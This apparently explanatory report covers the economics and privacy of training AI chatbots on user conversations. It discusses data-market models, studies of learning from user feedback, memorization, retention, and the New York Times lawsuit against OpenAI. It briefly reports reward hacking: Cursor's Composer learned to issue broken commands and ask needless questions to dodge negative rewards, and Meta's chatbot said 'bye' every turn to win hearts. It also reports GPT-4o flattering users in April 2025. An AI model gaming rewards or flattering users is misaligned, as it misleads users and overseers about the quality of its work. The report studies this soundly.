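These results rest on several assumptions, and AI providers fit some of them badly:

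- Each company sells a single product with one level of privacy. This is why a monopolist in the model pools everyone on one service, and why competition is needed to bring in a more private one. The provider in the versioning example has no competitors and sells a private plan anyway, because it can offer two.
- Serving another user costs nothing. Each chatbot reply uses computing power, so paying people to join is more expensive than it was for a search engine or an e-mail service.
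- Companies keep the privacy promises they make at the start. After Anthropic's change of terms in 2025, a user who had chosen Claude for its earlier policy could no longer rely on it.
- Users know what each company does with their data, and every one of them signs up with somebody.

The model also predicts that companies under competitive pressure will mostly rely on one source of income. ChatGPT Plus does not fit, since OpenAI both charges subscribers and trains on their conversations by default. In the model, only a company with market power does this. A simpler explanation is that many subscribers have not noticed the training setting, but the model rules this out by assuming that users are informed.

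Acemoglu and colleagues are more pessimistic about competition. In their model, when two platforms bid for users, some users may move to a smaller platform where fewer people like them share data. This can raise the price of their data, but users lose the benefits of being on the same platform, and the overall outcome can be worse than under a monopoly. The argument fits social networks better than chatbots, because people care much less whether their friends use the same chatbot.

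### When sharing helps other people

The models discussed so far focus on harm, but data can also benefit people who never supplied it. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2020) starts from the fact that many companies can use the same data at once without using it up. If a nurse corrects a chatbot's explanation of a drug interaction, the correction can improve the answers thousands of other people receive, and the provider can use it again for its next model. Jones and Tonetti conclude that society may gain from wide use of data even after accounting for privacy concerns.

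*Consumers should own their data* argues that companies waste data by keeping it to themselves for fear that rivals will overtake them. It notes that people get Gmail and Tesla cars partly in exchange for giving each company exclusive rights to their data, which holds back competition. The column proposes letting consumers own their data and sell it to many companies. In its model, this comes close to the best possible outcome because consumers weigh their privacy against the money.

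That remedy is easier to accept for driving data than for intimate conversations. If someone sold a record of her panic attacks to five AI companies, any of them could leak it. Reusing data also has limits. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, point out that datasets age and that test questions lose their value once they leak into training data. They also note that the value of data depends on what the buyer already holds, so the same conversation may be worth much more to a new company than to OpenAI.

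When a benefit goes to everyone, each person has a reason to let others provide it. Suppose a model has 100 users, and each user who shares her conversations makes it worth 10 cents more to every user, at a cost to herself of $3. Sharing creates $10 of benefit, but she receives only 10 cents of it, so she opts out. If she alone opts out, she still gets $9.90 of benefit from the others and avoids the $3 cost. But if everyone opts out, each person gives up a $10 improvement to save $3 and is $7 worse off than if all had shared.

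This is the best economic argument for training by default. It supports Microsoft's claim that varied conversations help its chatbot serve more languages and cultures, and it counts against the opt-in rule that King and colleagues want. The size of the problem depends on how much the last few conversations improve the model, which is an empirical question. If a model learns most of what it can from 80 of 100 users, the other 20 can opt out without making it much worse for anyone. A provider can also pay for data, as OpenAI does with its free tokens, because it earns money from a better model.

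Bergemann and colleagues show that a market for data can produce either a harmful or a beneficial externality. In their model, an intermediary buys data from consumers and sells it to a company that uses it to set prices. All consumers, including those who refused to contribute, also learn from the pooled data. If everyone values a new product equally but each person has only a rough idea of its worth, the company can use other people's data to infer what a person who refused would pay. If she already had a good idea of the product's worth, she learns little from the data and faces a price better matched to what she would pay.

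Patients may instead differ in how much a therapy helps them, while a shared experience distorts all their impressions in the same way. Each patient can then work out the distortion from the average impression and correct her own. The seller still learns nothing about a patient who withholds her data. Sharing therefore benefits patients, but the intermediary cannot profit from it, because each patient can learn from the others for free and wants full compensation for sharing her own data. As a result, the market produces too little sharing.

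When people's tastes are partly shared and an intermediary removes identities from the data it buys, the payment each person receives falls towards zero as more people join. The total paid out stays below a fixed limit, while the intermediary's income keeps growing with the number of people. If the intermediary passes on identities, each person's payment does not fall to zero, because only she can reveal how her tastes differ from other people's. An intermediary that buys data for use in setting prices therefore has a reason to anonymise it.

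### How well the models fit language-model training

Most of these models concern companies that want to know something about a particular person, whereas a provider that trains a language model mainly wants better answers, so the harm is different. If Ana and Ben each stand to lose $10 because a hacker might steal their transcripts or a contractor might read them, Ben still stands to lose $10 after Ana shares, not $3.60. A provider that values his conversations at $6 would not pay enough to buy them. The mechanism that makes data too cheap in *Too Much Data* is therefore weaker when the data is used for training.

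One person's disclosures can still reduce another person's privacy. If a woman tells a chatbot about her brother's drinking, he has less privacy left to protect. King and colleagues worry about inferences about non-users. Models could also draw such inferences about people who opted out, although one more person's chats would add little to a model's ability to do so.

In the models of Acemoglu and colleagues and of Choi and colleagues, the company gains by knowing more about individuals. Jones and Tonetti instead treat data as an input that improves a product, with machine learning as their main example, and stress that it can be useful even when anonymous. Their model fits chatbot training more closely, and it makes free-riding by people who opt out a more natural concern than low prices. But it deliberately leaves out price discrimination, so it is a poor guide to what happens if a provider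 also uses conversations to sort its customers.

Advertising fits the models of inference much better. A company that chooses ads from a person's conversations wants to predict her needs, and it can learn from other people's data what a request for low-sugar dinners tends to mean. If she turns personalisation off, the company can still guess her needs from data about people like her. If AI providers earn more from ads, the worry about underpriced data will apply to them more directly.

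Free opt-outs are harder to reconcile with the models in which people sell their data, because those models all assume that people notice the choice and weigh it correctly. Someone who valued keeping her chats out of training at even $1 would turn training off in ChatGPT, since opting out is free and OpenAI pays her nothing to leave it on. Only people who did not mind, or who wanted to help, would share. If many people who do mind leave the setting on, these models cannot explain why, because the reason must lie in what users notice and understand.

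## What user conversations are worth to AI developers

The versioning example assumed that each customer's conversations were worth $8 a month to the provider. Outsiders can't look up the real figure, but they can get some evidence of it from studies in which researchers trained models on real conversations and measured the improvement, and from what companies give up to get the data.

### From a chat to a better model

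In a data flywheel, a company records what people ask its product and how they react, selects the records worth learning from, and trains a model on them. If the product improves, more people use it and the company has more to record.

WildChat is a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. Its creators gave people free access to OpenAI's models in return for the logs, according to *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025). For *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), Jin, Xu and colleagues at Meta and Johns Hopkins University used a model to sort the WildChat users' messages. About 27% opened a conversation, 40% moved on to something new, and another 27% asked ChatGPT to try again and indicated what was wrong. Only 1.25% were praise. After the fifth turn of a conversation, 83% of users' messages were corrections.

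Few people press the feedback buttons. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about one reply in a thousand.

Much of the value of user conversations depends on which examples developers select for training. Jin and colleagues' model gained 3.3 points on standard benchmarks when they trained it on everything they had extracted from users' corrections, and 17.7 points when they first used a scoring model to remove the poor examples.

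### When it pays to sell below cost

Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, model two competing companies that use data from their customers to improve their products. Because data from today's customers will make its product better, a company may sell at a loss to win them. The most it will lose is the present value of the extra future profit it would earn if it, rather than its rival, won these customers.

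Suppose two identical AI assistants each cost $100 a year per customer to run. One year of data makes an assistant worth $10 a year more to every customer from then on, and further data adds nothing. The company that wins the first year can then charge $110, because its rival has only the unimproved product to sell at $100. If money a year from now is worth 10% less than money today, those future gains are worth:

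$10 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = $90

Both companies will therefore accept a loss of up to $90 per customer in the first year, and competition pushes the price down to $10. The winner only earns back its loss over the following years. Customers as a group receive the full value of the data, but as a discount at the start, so someone who signs up in the third year misses the discount and pays $110.

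A rule against using customers' data would remove the discount that companies offer to get it. Hagiu and Wright warn in *Data-enabled learning* that privacy restrictions can hurt customers, and say the same about making leading companies share data with rivals. A rival that expects to receive the data anyway has less reason to offer customers a low price. In their model, forced sharing can still help customers, depending on how good the rival's product is.

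A company will accept a bigger loss to get data when it has more left to learn. Hagiu and Wright point out in *Is knowledge power?* that a company with less data but more to gain from new data can afford bigger subsidies than the market leader. This may help explain why Meta offers a large discount for conversations, while OpenAI caps its free tokens. By one estimate that King and colleagues cite, ChatGPT has more than half of the US chatbot market, so OpenAI already has plenty of conversations to learn from.

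The model fits free plans less well because it assumes prices stay above zero. If both products were always free, customers would pick whichever was better at the moment and ignore which would improve faster. An AI company can avoid this problem by offering free users more messages or a better AI model, which works like a further discount.

Hagiu and Wright also separate learning that helps everyone from learning that helps only the customer who supplied the data, such as a chatbot remembering a user's allergies. Remembering such details makes it harder for the user to leave, but it does not require training a model on the user's conversations. A ChatGPT user can turn training off and keep the memory feature.

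*Contracting, Pricing, and Data Collection Under the AI Flywheel Effect* (Gurkan and de Véricourt, 2022) finds that collecting more data from each user can, past a certain point, reduce a firm's profit. It studies a firm that hires an outside provider to build its algorithm, where the amount of data affects how hard the provider works. If the provider's effort improves accuracy more when data is plentiful, the firm sets its price lower than it otherwise would, which brings in more users and data. If effort improves accuracy less when data is plentiful, the firm sets its price higher.

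This describes a shop that buys its chatbot from another company better than it describes OpenAI, which trains its own models. Chen and Zhang (2025) apply similar reasoning to generative AI companies that sell both directly to users and through other industries. They too find that cutting the direct price to gain usage data can raise profits, and that collecting too much data from each user may lower them.

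### What training on real conversations has achieved

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained models on conversations that nobody had labelled. Their method relies on the user's next message. If someone asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains, the researchers show the model the complaint and recalculate how likely it would have been to choose each word of its original reply. Training then makes each word more or less likely, depending on whether the complaint raised or lowered its probability.

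In one study, researchers trained four small open models using 14,000 WildChat conversations. Win rates rose by between 0.9 and 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares replies with those of a reference model. Scores for following instructions rose by at most 1.3 points, and one model's score on hard maths and coding prompts fell from 9.0 to 7.8. The researchers compared each model with itself before training, so the results show that conversations contain something useful, but not that they are better than other training data.

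Jin and colleagues come closer to isolating what user feedback adds. They had a judge compare replies from a small Llama model, made by Meta, with ChatGPT's on conversations held back from training, and the Llama model won 32.5% of the time. They then had the model rewrite its unsatisfactory replies using users' feedback and trained it to prefer the rewrites, which raised its win rate to 52.0%. A version trained on rewrites made without the feedback won 46.3%, so about 14 of the 19.5 points gained did not depend on the feedback. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, the two versions scored almost the same, 35.2% with feedback and 34.7% without. Both versions learned from real users' requests, which may be the more valuable part of a conversation.

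Variety among users also mattered. Data from 1,268 people improved the model more than the same amount from ten. A company therefore gains more when many people share a little than when a few share a lot, which is a reason to collect data from most users by default. But a product like ChatGPT, which had 700 million users in August 2025, could get data from 1,268 people through volunteers alone. These studies don't show whether training on hundreds of millions of people's chats adds much beyond a well-chosen sample.

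Cruder methods did worse. Liu and colleagues trained two models towards replies that users had praised and away from replies they had criticised. On WildBench, a set of difficult real-world requests, one model's score dropped from 26.0 to 21.3 with data from one source and to 24.3 with data from another. The second model improved with one source and hardly changed with the other. Both models did better when trained on answers from GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, to randomly chosen user requests.

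### Coding assistants that learn from live use

Programmers give clearer feedback than chat users because they either keep a suggestion or delete it. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains on these decisions as they happen. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Cursor says it needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next round of training.

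The version released in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Programmers therefore probably accepted about as many suggestions in total as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with fewer unwanted interruptions.

Cursor does something similar with Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Cursor's *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026) describes releasing a new version as often as every five hours. According to a summary by the news aggregator daily.dev, programmers kept Composer's edits 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. These improvements are small, but a company that retrains several times a day could build on them quickly. Cursor prefers real users to simulated ones because people are much harder to simulate than the computers they use.

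Composer also found ways to score well without doing better work. It learned to issue broken commands to avoid negative rewards, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions.

GitHub had a related problem with Copilot. Its paper *The road to better completions* explains that focusing heavily on how often programmers accept suggestions can favour short, simple ones. GitHub began to also measure how much accepted code stays in the final program, and reports a 20% improvement on that measure. For another Copilot model, which suggests the next edit, GitHub built an automatic grader to judge its suggestions on unlabelled code. A good grader can provide some of the feedback that would otherwise come from users' reactions.

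### When users reward the wrong thing

Meta tested how training on users' approval affected its chatbot. Han and colleagues took a million examples, a tenth of which users had marked with a heart, and trained a model to predict which replies people would love. They used its predictions as a reward in training the chatbot, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and gave each version at least a million prompts from real users.

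The version with the strongest emphasis on hearts received 28% more of them (128 per 100,000 replies instead of 100), but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. A milder version received 9.7% more hearts and scored 4% lower on helpfulness. People often leave a heart when a conversation ends, so the strongest version sometimes said "bye" at every turn, even when the user had not finished. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, which are among the conversations people would least like a stranger to read.

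On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users began posting examples of the chatbot praising bad ideas and encouraging angry or impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users. OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

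OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode can't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings. OpenAI said only that users' feedback can favour agreeable replies and had probably made the problem worse. Meta's experiment is better evidence of cause and effect because its versions differed only in how much weight they gave to hearts.

Because of these failures, people can use a product more without it being better. In Meta's data, users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. That is only a correlation, but a company that judges its chatbot by whether people return could mistake flattery for quality.

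Users can also reward failure without knowing it. In *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), small models learned every night from simulated users' reactions to that day's work. One system for reading those reactions mistook polite thanks after a failed attempt for approval, and three of the five models that learned from it collapsed. In a customer-service test, the simulated customers could not see whether the model had completed their task, and 80% of what it learned from consisted of failures they had thanked it for. Commercial models are far larger, and their makers can check the data more carefully. But someone who thanks a chatbot for wrong tax advice leaves the same misleading record, and even a careful reading of her message won't reveal the mistake.

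Some users praise a model for doing things it should have refused. Liu and colleagues found that requests leading to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because users praised models for giving in to them. *WildReward* (2026), which trains a scoring model on real conversations, includes a step that checks whether a refusal was justified before treating a user's annoyance as a mark against the response. Such checks cost money, so raw conversations are worth less than their volume suggests.

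### What companies buy instead

AI companies with hundreds of millions of users still pay for other data. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list deals such as Google's $60 million a year for Reddit posts and OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, worth more than $250 million over five years. Mercor, which hires specialists to produce training material, has annual revenue of $450 million. If users' chats could teach a model medicine or law as well as doctors and lawyers can, AI companies would have little reason to spend so much on experts.

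A rough price comparison supports the same conclusion. HarperCollins licensed books for AI training at $5,000 each. For a book of 100,000 words, or about 133,000 tokens, that is about $37,500 per million tokens. The free tokens OpenAI gives to API customers who share their traffic are worth at most $60 per million. This gap overstates the difference in usefulness, because the book price also covers copyright permission, and part of the shared traffic is text that OpenAI's own models wrote.

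Synthetic data, which a model generates, is another substitute. Jin and colleagues could find no public collection of real conversations in which users point out errors in maths solutions, so they simulated the users. Training on these exchanges raised a model's average score on four reasoning tests from 26.5 to 31.8. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas argue that synthetic data can't fully replace varied real-world data, especially for unusual cases. User conversations are probably most useful for learning what people want, how they phrase it and where a product fails them, and less useful for teaching a model facts or difficult reasoning.

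### Why business customers are exempt

By default, providers don't train on business customers' data. This seems odd if conversations are valuable, since a company's engineers and lawyers presumably ask harder questions than most people do at home. Business data may be less useful than it looks. Alternatively, businesses may have the bargaining power to refuse, and using their data may carry too much legal risk.

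The conduct of OpenAI and GitHub is evidence against the first explanation. OpenAI offers API customers free tokens in exchange for their traffic, and GitHub found data from Microsoft employees useful for improving Copilot.

The best evidence of legal risk is that Google protects unpaid Gemini API prompts in Europe but not in the United States. Developers in both places probably send similar prompts, so the value of their data doesn't easily explain the difference. Businesses also hold information about their clients that they may have no right to share.

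Bargaining power explains less, because a hobbyist who spends 35 cents a month on OpenAI's API has no leverage yet gets the same training default as a bank. Large customers may have won terms that OpenAI then applied to everyone. Alternatively, the harm from disclosure may be enough to explain the default. If a law firm would lose more from a leak than its conversations are worth to the provider, selling it a private service is better for both sides, as with the professionals in the versioning example.

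Legal risk and the harm disclosure could cause therefore explain the exemption for business data better than low value does. It is still uncertain whether business data is worth more than consumers' chats. A customer-service system may send millions of nearly identical requests, and the finding about variety among users suggests that a model would learn little from them. If business data and consumers' chats are worth about the same, companies train on the chats mainly because they are cheaper to collect.

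### What companies' conduct reveals

Switching training on by default costs a company almost nothing, so it shows only that the company expects the data's value to outweigh the complaints. Decisions that require a company to give something up are better evidence of how much it values the data. When Anthropic began training on consumer chats by default in 2025, it gave up a policy that had set Claude apart from its rivals. Meta gave up most of the price it would have charged for the conversations it collects, if those users would otherwise have paid in full.

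OpenAI's free tokens are weaker evidence of what conversations are worth. The daily cap suggests that OpenAI gains little from more traffic of the same kind, though it may also exist to stop customers from sending junk to earn tokens. Free subscriptions, such as the year of ChatGPT Go that OpenAI offered in India, could be meant to gain data or simply to win customers before rivals do.

Retention periods are harder to interpret. Safety alone can't explain Anthropic's five-year retention period, because it falls to 30 days when users refuse training. King and colleagues found that some of the six companies they studied keep chats indefinitely and that four appear to train on children's chats. They infer that the need for training data pushes developers to collect as much as they can from their customers. That inference is reasonable, but it is based on the companies' policies, which could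 also result from cheap storage and legal caution.

### Selling privacy

Some companies see a market in people who don't want to trade their conversations for free access. The Swiss company Proton, best known for encrypted email, launched a chatbot called Lumo in 2025 and says it keeps no logs and does not train on chats. Lumo has a free version with usage limits, so a company can offer a free plan without training on users' chats, at least if it earns money from other subscriptions.

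A company can go back on a promise like this, as Anthropic did. Private inference replaces part of the promise with a technical barrier. Before sending a message, the user's device checks a cryptographic record of the software running in a sealed part of the server's processor, and encrypts the message so that only that part can read it. The model writes its reply there, and the server then deletes the conversation. Apple's Private Cloud Compute works along these lines for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, and Apple publishes the server software so that outside researchers can inspect it.

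Even with this protection, users have to trust the maker of the processor, and researchers with physical access to the machine have extracted secrets from some of these chips. But a company that wanted to start training on the conversations would have to change the software, which outsiders could notice, instead of just editing its terms.

Private inference also prevents a company from using conversations to improve its product, because it has no logs to learn from. Apple can make up for that loss by selling phones. Google uses private inference for some AI features on its Pixel phones but trains on Gemini app chats by default. A small company has to charge for private inference. In January 2026, Confer, an encrypted chatbot from Moxie Marlinspike, co-founder of the messaging app Signal, limited free users to 20 messages a day and charged $35 a month for unlimited use, $15 more than ChatGPT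 Plus.

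## What can happen to conversations that are shared

Someone who pays $35 a month for Confer's encrypted chats gets protection against several harms, some much better documented than others. Researchers have measured how often models repeat their training text, and court orders show which stored chats a judge can access. Evidence on profiling for advertising mostly describes what companies could do.

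### When a model repeats its training text

A model can sometimes reproduce a passage from its training data word for word, even though it does not store a copy of each conversation it trains on. Researchers call this verbatim memorization. They have measured it mostly on books, websites and code, because outsiders cannot see which chats went into ChatGPT or Gemini.

Recent measurements have found low rates of memorization. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) compares a model trained on a large collection of Python functions with a reference model that was not. The comparison is necessary because a competent model can write a common function without having seen that copy of it. For 0.5% of the functions, only the first model produced a nearly identical version. The rate was up to 50% lower for a smaller model with the same training data. A 0.5% rate would mean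 5,000 in every million chats, but nobody has shown that the rate holds for chats. Chats may be harder to memorize because they are less repetitive than code.

*TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model for European languages, reports a test on 965 documents from the model's training data. On average, the model's continuations used different words from the originals. One exception was a long Estonian medical text, which the model reproduced in part. That text appeared five times in the training data, and also in translation.

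*The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, identifies duplicated training data as a common reason models reproduce text exactly. A chat that someone typed once is therefore probably less likely to be reproduced than a web page copied a thousand times. But if a job applicant pastes the same CV into thirty chats, the model gets thirty chances to memorize her phone number, unless the provider first removes duplicates or personal details.

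Developers can reduce the risk that a model will reproduce its training text. Apertus, an open multilingual model, was trained with a method that skips some words in each passage so that the model never learns an unbroken sequence. *Apertus* (2025) reports that even when a text appeared 128 times in training, both sizes of the model reproduced it no more closely than a text they had never seen. Christakis wants chatbot providers to publish their safeguards and how much risk remains.

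A low average does not rule out long reproductions of particular texts. *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, Christakis's article about his audit, cites a Stanford and Yale study that got leading commercial models to reproduce thousands of words of their training data. The researchers were trying to do this, and the texts were books, which tend to exist in many copies.

Tests for exact copying can also miss facts that a model restates in its own words. *FictionalQA* (2025) notes that models very often learn a fact without memorizing any document that contains it. For example, a model could learn from someone's chat that a named doctor was under investigation, then reveal this without copying the chat's wording.

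No major chatbot is publicly known to have trained on an ordinary user's private chat and then repeated it to someone else. In the closest case, South Korea's data protection regulator fined the company Scatter Lab in 2021. Scatter Lab had built a chatbot, Lee Luda, from private KakaoTalk messages that people had uploaded to another of its apps. Lee Luda picked its replies from about 100 million real sentences, so it could send a stranger something a person had written. ChatGPT composes each reply, which makes this much less likely.

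The lack of known cases is reassuring but not conclusive, because a person whose words turned up in someone else's chat would rarely find out, and the other user would have no reason to think the words came from a real person.

### The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme discovery

In autumn 2026 a biologist raised the possibility that Claude had learned from his team's unpublished research. On 23 September, Anthropic had announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its AI agents had searched DNA data and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. About 950 agents had searched for 21 hours. Anthropic said Claude had done this "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

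Mario Rodríguez Mestre, of the University of Copenhagen, and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had not yet published the work. The team regularly used Anthropic's models to write code and draft papers, and had shared unpublished findings with Claude. Mestre told The New York Times that he worried the information had gone into training later models. The Irish Times reprinted the newspaper's September report as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

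Bot Mutiny's blog post *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reply to the newspaper. The company said that it was "not aware of any previously published work" describing the system, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that the scientists in its molecular biology group could not see those transcripts.

Only the second and third parts address Mestre's concern, since his work was unpublished. Taken literally, the second part rules out training on any user's chats, which is surprising because Anthropic's consumer terms have allowed such training since autumn 2025. The statement could still be true if Anthropic had not yet used those chats when it trained the model in question. Anthropic may also have meant only that model, but the quote doesn't specify a model or period.

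The third part covers only one team at the company. It is also unclear whether "transcripts" includes files that Claude opens in other services. In an interview in Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026), Mestre said Claude had been able to reach parts of his research environment, including Slack messages and project files on Google Drive.

Mestre's own claims are limited. In CNN's October report, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026), he called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding" as his team's but did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. In the Sabah interview, he said the two teams had found the same genes in the same viruses, but he could not say whether Claude had drawn on his data. He also said Anthropic had given Claude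 a narrow question and a dataset that experts had already processed.

Those last points make a leak a less likely explanation. Agents looking for unusual enzymes of one type in a prepared dataset could have found this system without help from Mestre's chats. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told The New York Times that "many of us know about these systems." Anthropic's denial is also direct. The overlap is therefore weak evidence that Claude learned from the team's work.

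But Mestre has no way to check. He would need to know which of the team's accounts allowed training, what Anthropic collected from them, and when it trained the model that made the find. He has called for explicit consent instead of unclear defaults, and for controls that let researchers audit which connected services an AI agent can reach. *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado* (Martínez Ron, 2026) reports that he has also said he will stop using Claude.

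Christakis asked all five chatbots in his audit whether unpublished academic ideas could leak to other users. Each called the risk very or extremely low, then recommended precautions such as giving a new concept a code name. These answers are poor evidence about the risk, since a chatbot has no inside knowledge of how its maker will use a conversation. They do show that users who ask will get advice that is hard to act on.

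### What staff can read and how long records last

Reporting on OpenAI's contractors shows that sensitive details reach them, but it does not document misuse. There is no comparable public evidence of a reviewer identifying a user and harming them.

Christakis found that all five providers reserve the right to let people read chats, but only Gemini displays a clear warning in the app. All five also promise in some form not to sell users' data, but they can still share chats with companies that help run the service, such as cloud hosts, outside reviewers and customer-support firms. Contracts and data protection law limit what those companies may do, and some of the sharing serves safety, but users usually cannot tell which companies have access.

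Some records outlast the chat they come from. Christakis reports that one provider may keep conversations that its safety systems flag for up to two years, and the scores those systems assign for up to seven. He also warns about memory features, which build a profile of a user over months or years. Someone who stole an account's data could find a short profile listing the user's illnesses and debts more useful than thousands of separate chats.

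Businesses can buy shorter retention, but this can conflict with safety monitoring. Anthropic argues that some misuse, such as the theft of a company's login credentials, is hard to detect without monitoring traffic. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (Anthropic, 2026) proposed storing the data in cloud systems that the customer controls. Until the new system was ready, eligible customers would have zero data retention on two of Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. In November, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

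### The New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI

In 2025 a US court overrode OpenAI's promise to delete users' chats. The New York Times had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, claiming among other things that ChatGPT could reproduce its articles. On 13 May, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output it would otherwise have deleted. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), she wanted to find out whether the deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement by users.

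The order applied to chats that users had deleted and to temporary chats. It also applied to API output for paying customers, which OpenAI normally kept for 30 days, as Willison (2025), in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, pointed out. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) lists the plans:

| Covered by the order | Exempt |
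|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | ChatGPT Enterprise |
| ChatGPT Team, a business plan | ChatGPT Edu |
| API without a zero-retention agreement | API with a zero-retention agreement |

Exemption from the preservation order did not depend on price or the training setting. The order covered free users and Pro subscribers paying $200 a month, even if they had turned off training. It also covered small firms on the Team plan, although they had a business contract and their data was not used for training by default. API customers with zero retention were unaffected because OpenAI had no data of theirs to preserve.

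OpenAI objected that the order was far too broad and conflicted with its privacy commitments. Its duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025 under an agreement with the news organisations, which Wang confirmed in an order signed on 9 October.

OpenAI still holds some user data from April to September 2025, although not conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It must also keep data from accounts that the newspaper has flagged (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*). If an American wrote about her depression in June 2025 and deleted the chat that evening, OpenAI may therefore still have a copy.

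The order required OpenAI to keep chats but not to hand them over. OpenAI says that only a small, audited legal and security team can open the preserved data, and that it will not give the data to the newspaper or the court "at this time". In a separate dispute, the newspaper demanded 20 million ChatGPT conversations, and OpenAI fought the request as an invasion of users' privacy (*Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*). In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the sample with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld her order in January 2026. Removing names and addresses lowers the risk to users, but a long account of a divorce or an illness can still identify someone.

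### Leaks and public links

In July 2025 the magazine Fast Company reported that Google's search results included thousands of ChatGPT conversations. Users had created web links to these chats with ChatGPT's share button and ticked a box that allowed search engines to find them. Some conversations contained details about mental health, relationships or work that could identify the user. OpenAI removed the option within days and worked to get the links out of search results.

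These users had technically agreed to publication, so this was not a breach in the usual sense. Many probably meant to send a chat to a friend or save it for themselves, and did not expect strangers to find it through Google. Opting out of training would not have protected them, because search engines indexed the chats from public web pages.

In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million log entries that included users' chats. DeepSeek closed off access after Wiz reported the problem. Wiz showed that outsiders could have read the chats, but not that criminals had done so. There is little public evidence that people have lost money or jobs because a chatbot company leaked their conversations. Such harm may be rare, or victims may be unable to trace it to its source.

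### Profiles for advertisers

Advertising can reveal something about a person's conversations even without a leak. OpenAI gives advertisers only totals, but a person who clicks on an ad goes to the advertiser's own website. If the ad was shown because of a conversation about debt, the advertiser can guess that the visitor has been worrying about money and record that guess with whatever else it learns about her.

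This is an inference from how the ads work, and there are no documented cases of harm from it. Jennifer King's example of a diet question that eventually reaches an insurer is also hypothetical. Chats can reveal more than searches because people explain their circumstances in them. Christakis found that what users tell Gemini or Grok can also pass to the same company's other services, often automatically.

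### People who never agreed

Many conversations reveal information about people other than the user. Christakis gives the example of a user who writes that he has had headaches for three weeks and has not told his wife, because she is already worried about her mother's diagnosis. The message discloses his health and his mother-in-law's. He can delete the chat or turn off training, but his wife and her mother cannot, and they probably do not know the chat exists.

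Professionals can expose other people's data on a larger scale. In August 2024 the Dutch data protection authority reported that it had been notified of several data breaches in which employees had entered personal data into AI chatbots. In one, an employee of a GP practice had entered patients' medical data, against the practice's rules. A business contract with the chatbot provider would have protected the patients only if the employee had used an account it covered.

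Connected services also expose colleagues. When Mestre gave Claude access to Slack, Claude could access messages that other people had written. Those colleagues may have been happy with this, but the setting was on his account. In the Lee Luda case, the people who uploaded their messages had at least chosen to use the company's app, but the friends and partners they were messaging had not.

There is stronger evidence that people's data was exposed than that anyone was harmed. Nobody has shown, for example, that the Dutch patients' data reached another user. But those patients got nothing in return and nobody asked them, so the usual defence, that people accept a loss of privacy in exchange for a free or better service, does not apply to them.

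### Which protections close which routes

| Route to harm | Opting out of training | Business contract | What neither closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model repeats training text | Closes it for new chats, apart from feedback and safety exceptions | Closes it unless the customer agrees to share data | Text that a model has already learned |
| Human review | Does not close it, because safety review can continue | Closes it only if the provider stores nothing it could read | Review of stored chats for safety or abuse |
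| Long retention | Shortens it for Claude and Gemini, but not for saved ChatGPT conversations | Often lets the organisation set the period | Records that a provider must keep by law |
| Lawsuits | No effect on the 2025 order | Exempted Enterprise, Edu and zero-retention customers in 2025, but not Team | Court demands for records that still exist |
| Leaks and public links | Does not protect stored or shared chats | Reduces what can leak if retention is short | Breaches of stored data and links that users publish |
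| Profiling for ads | No effect, because ads have separate settings | Closes it in ChatGPT, which shows ads only on Free and Go | A later change in the provider's terms |
| Being described in someone else's chat | Works only if the person typing opts out | Works only if the person typing uses the business account | The person described has no setting to change |

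## What people pay for privacy when real money is at stake

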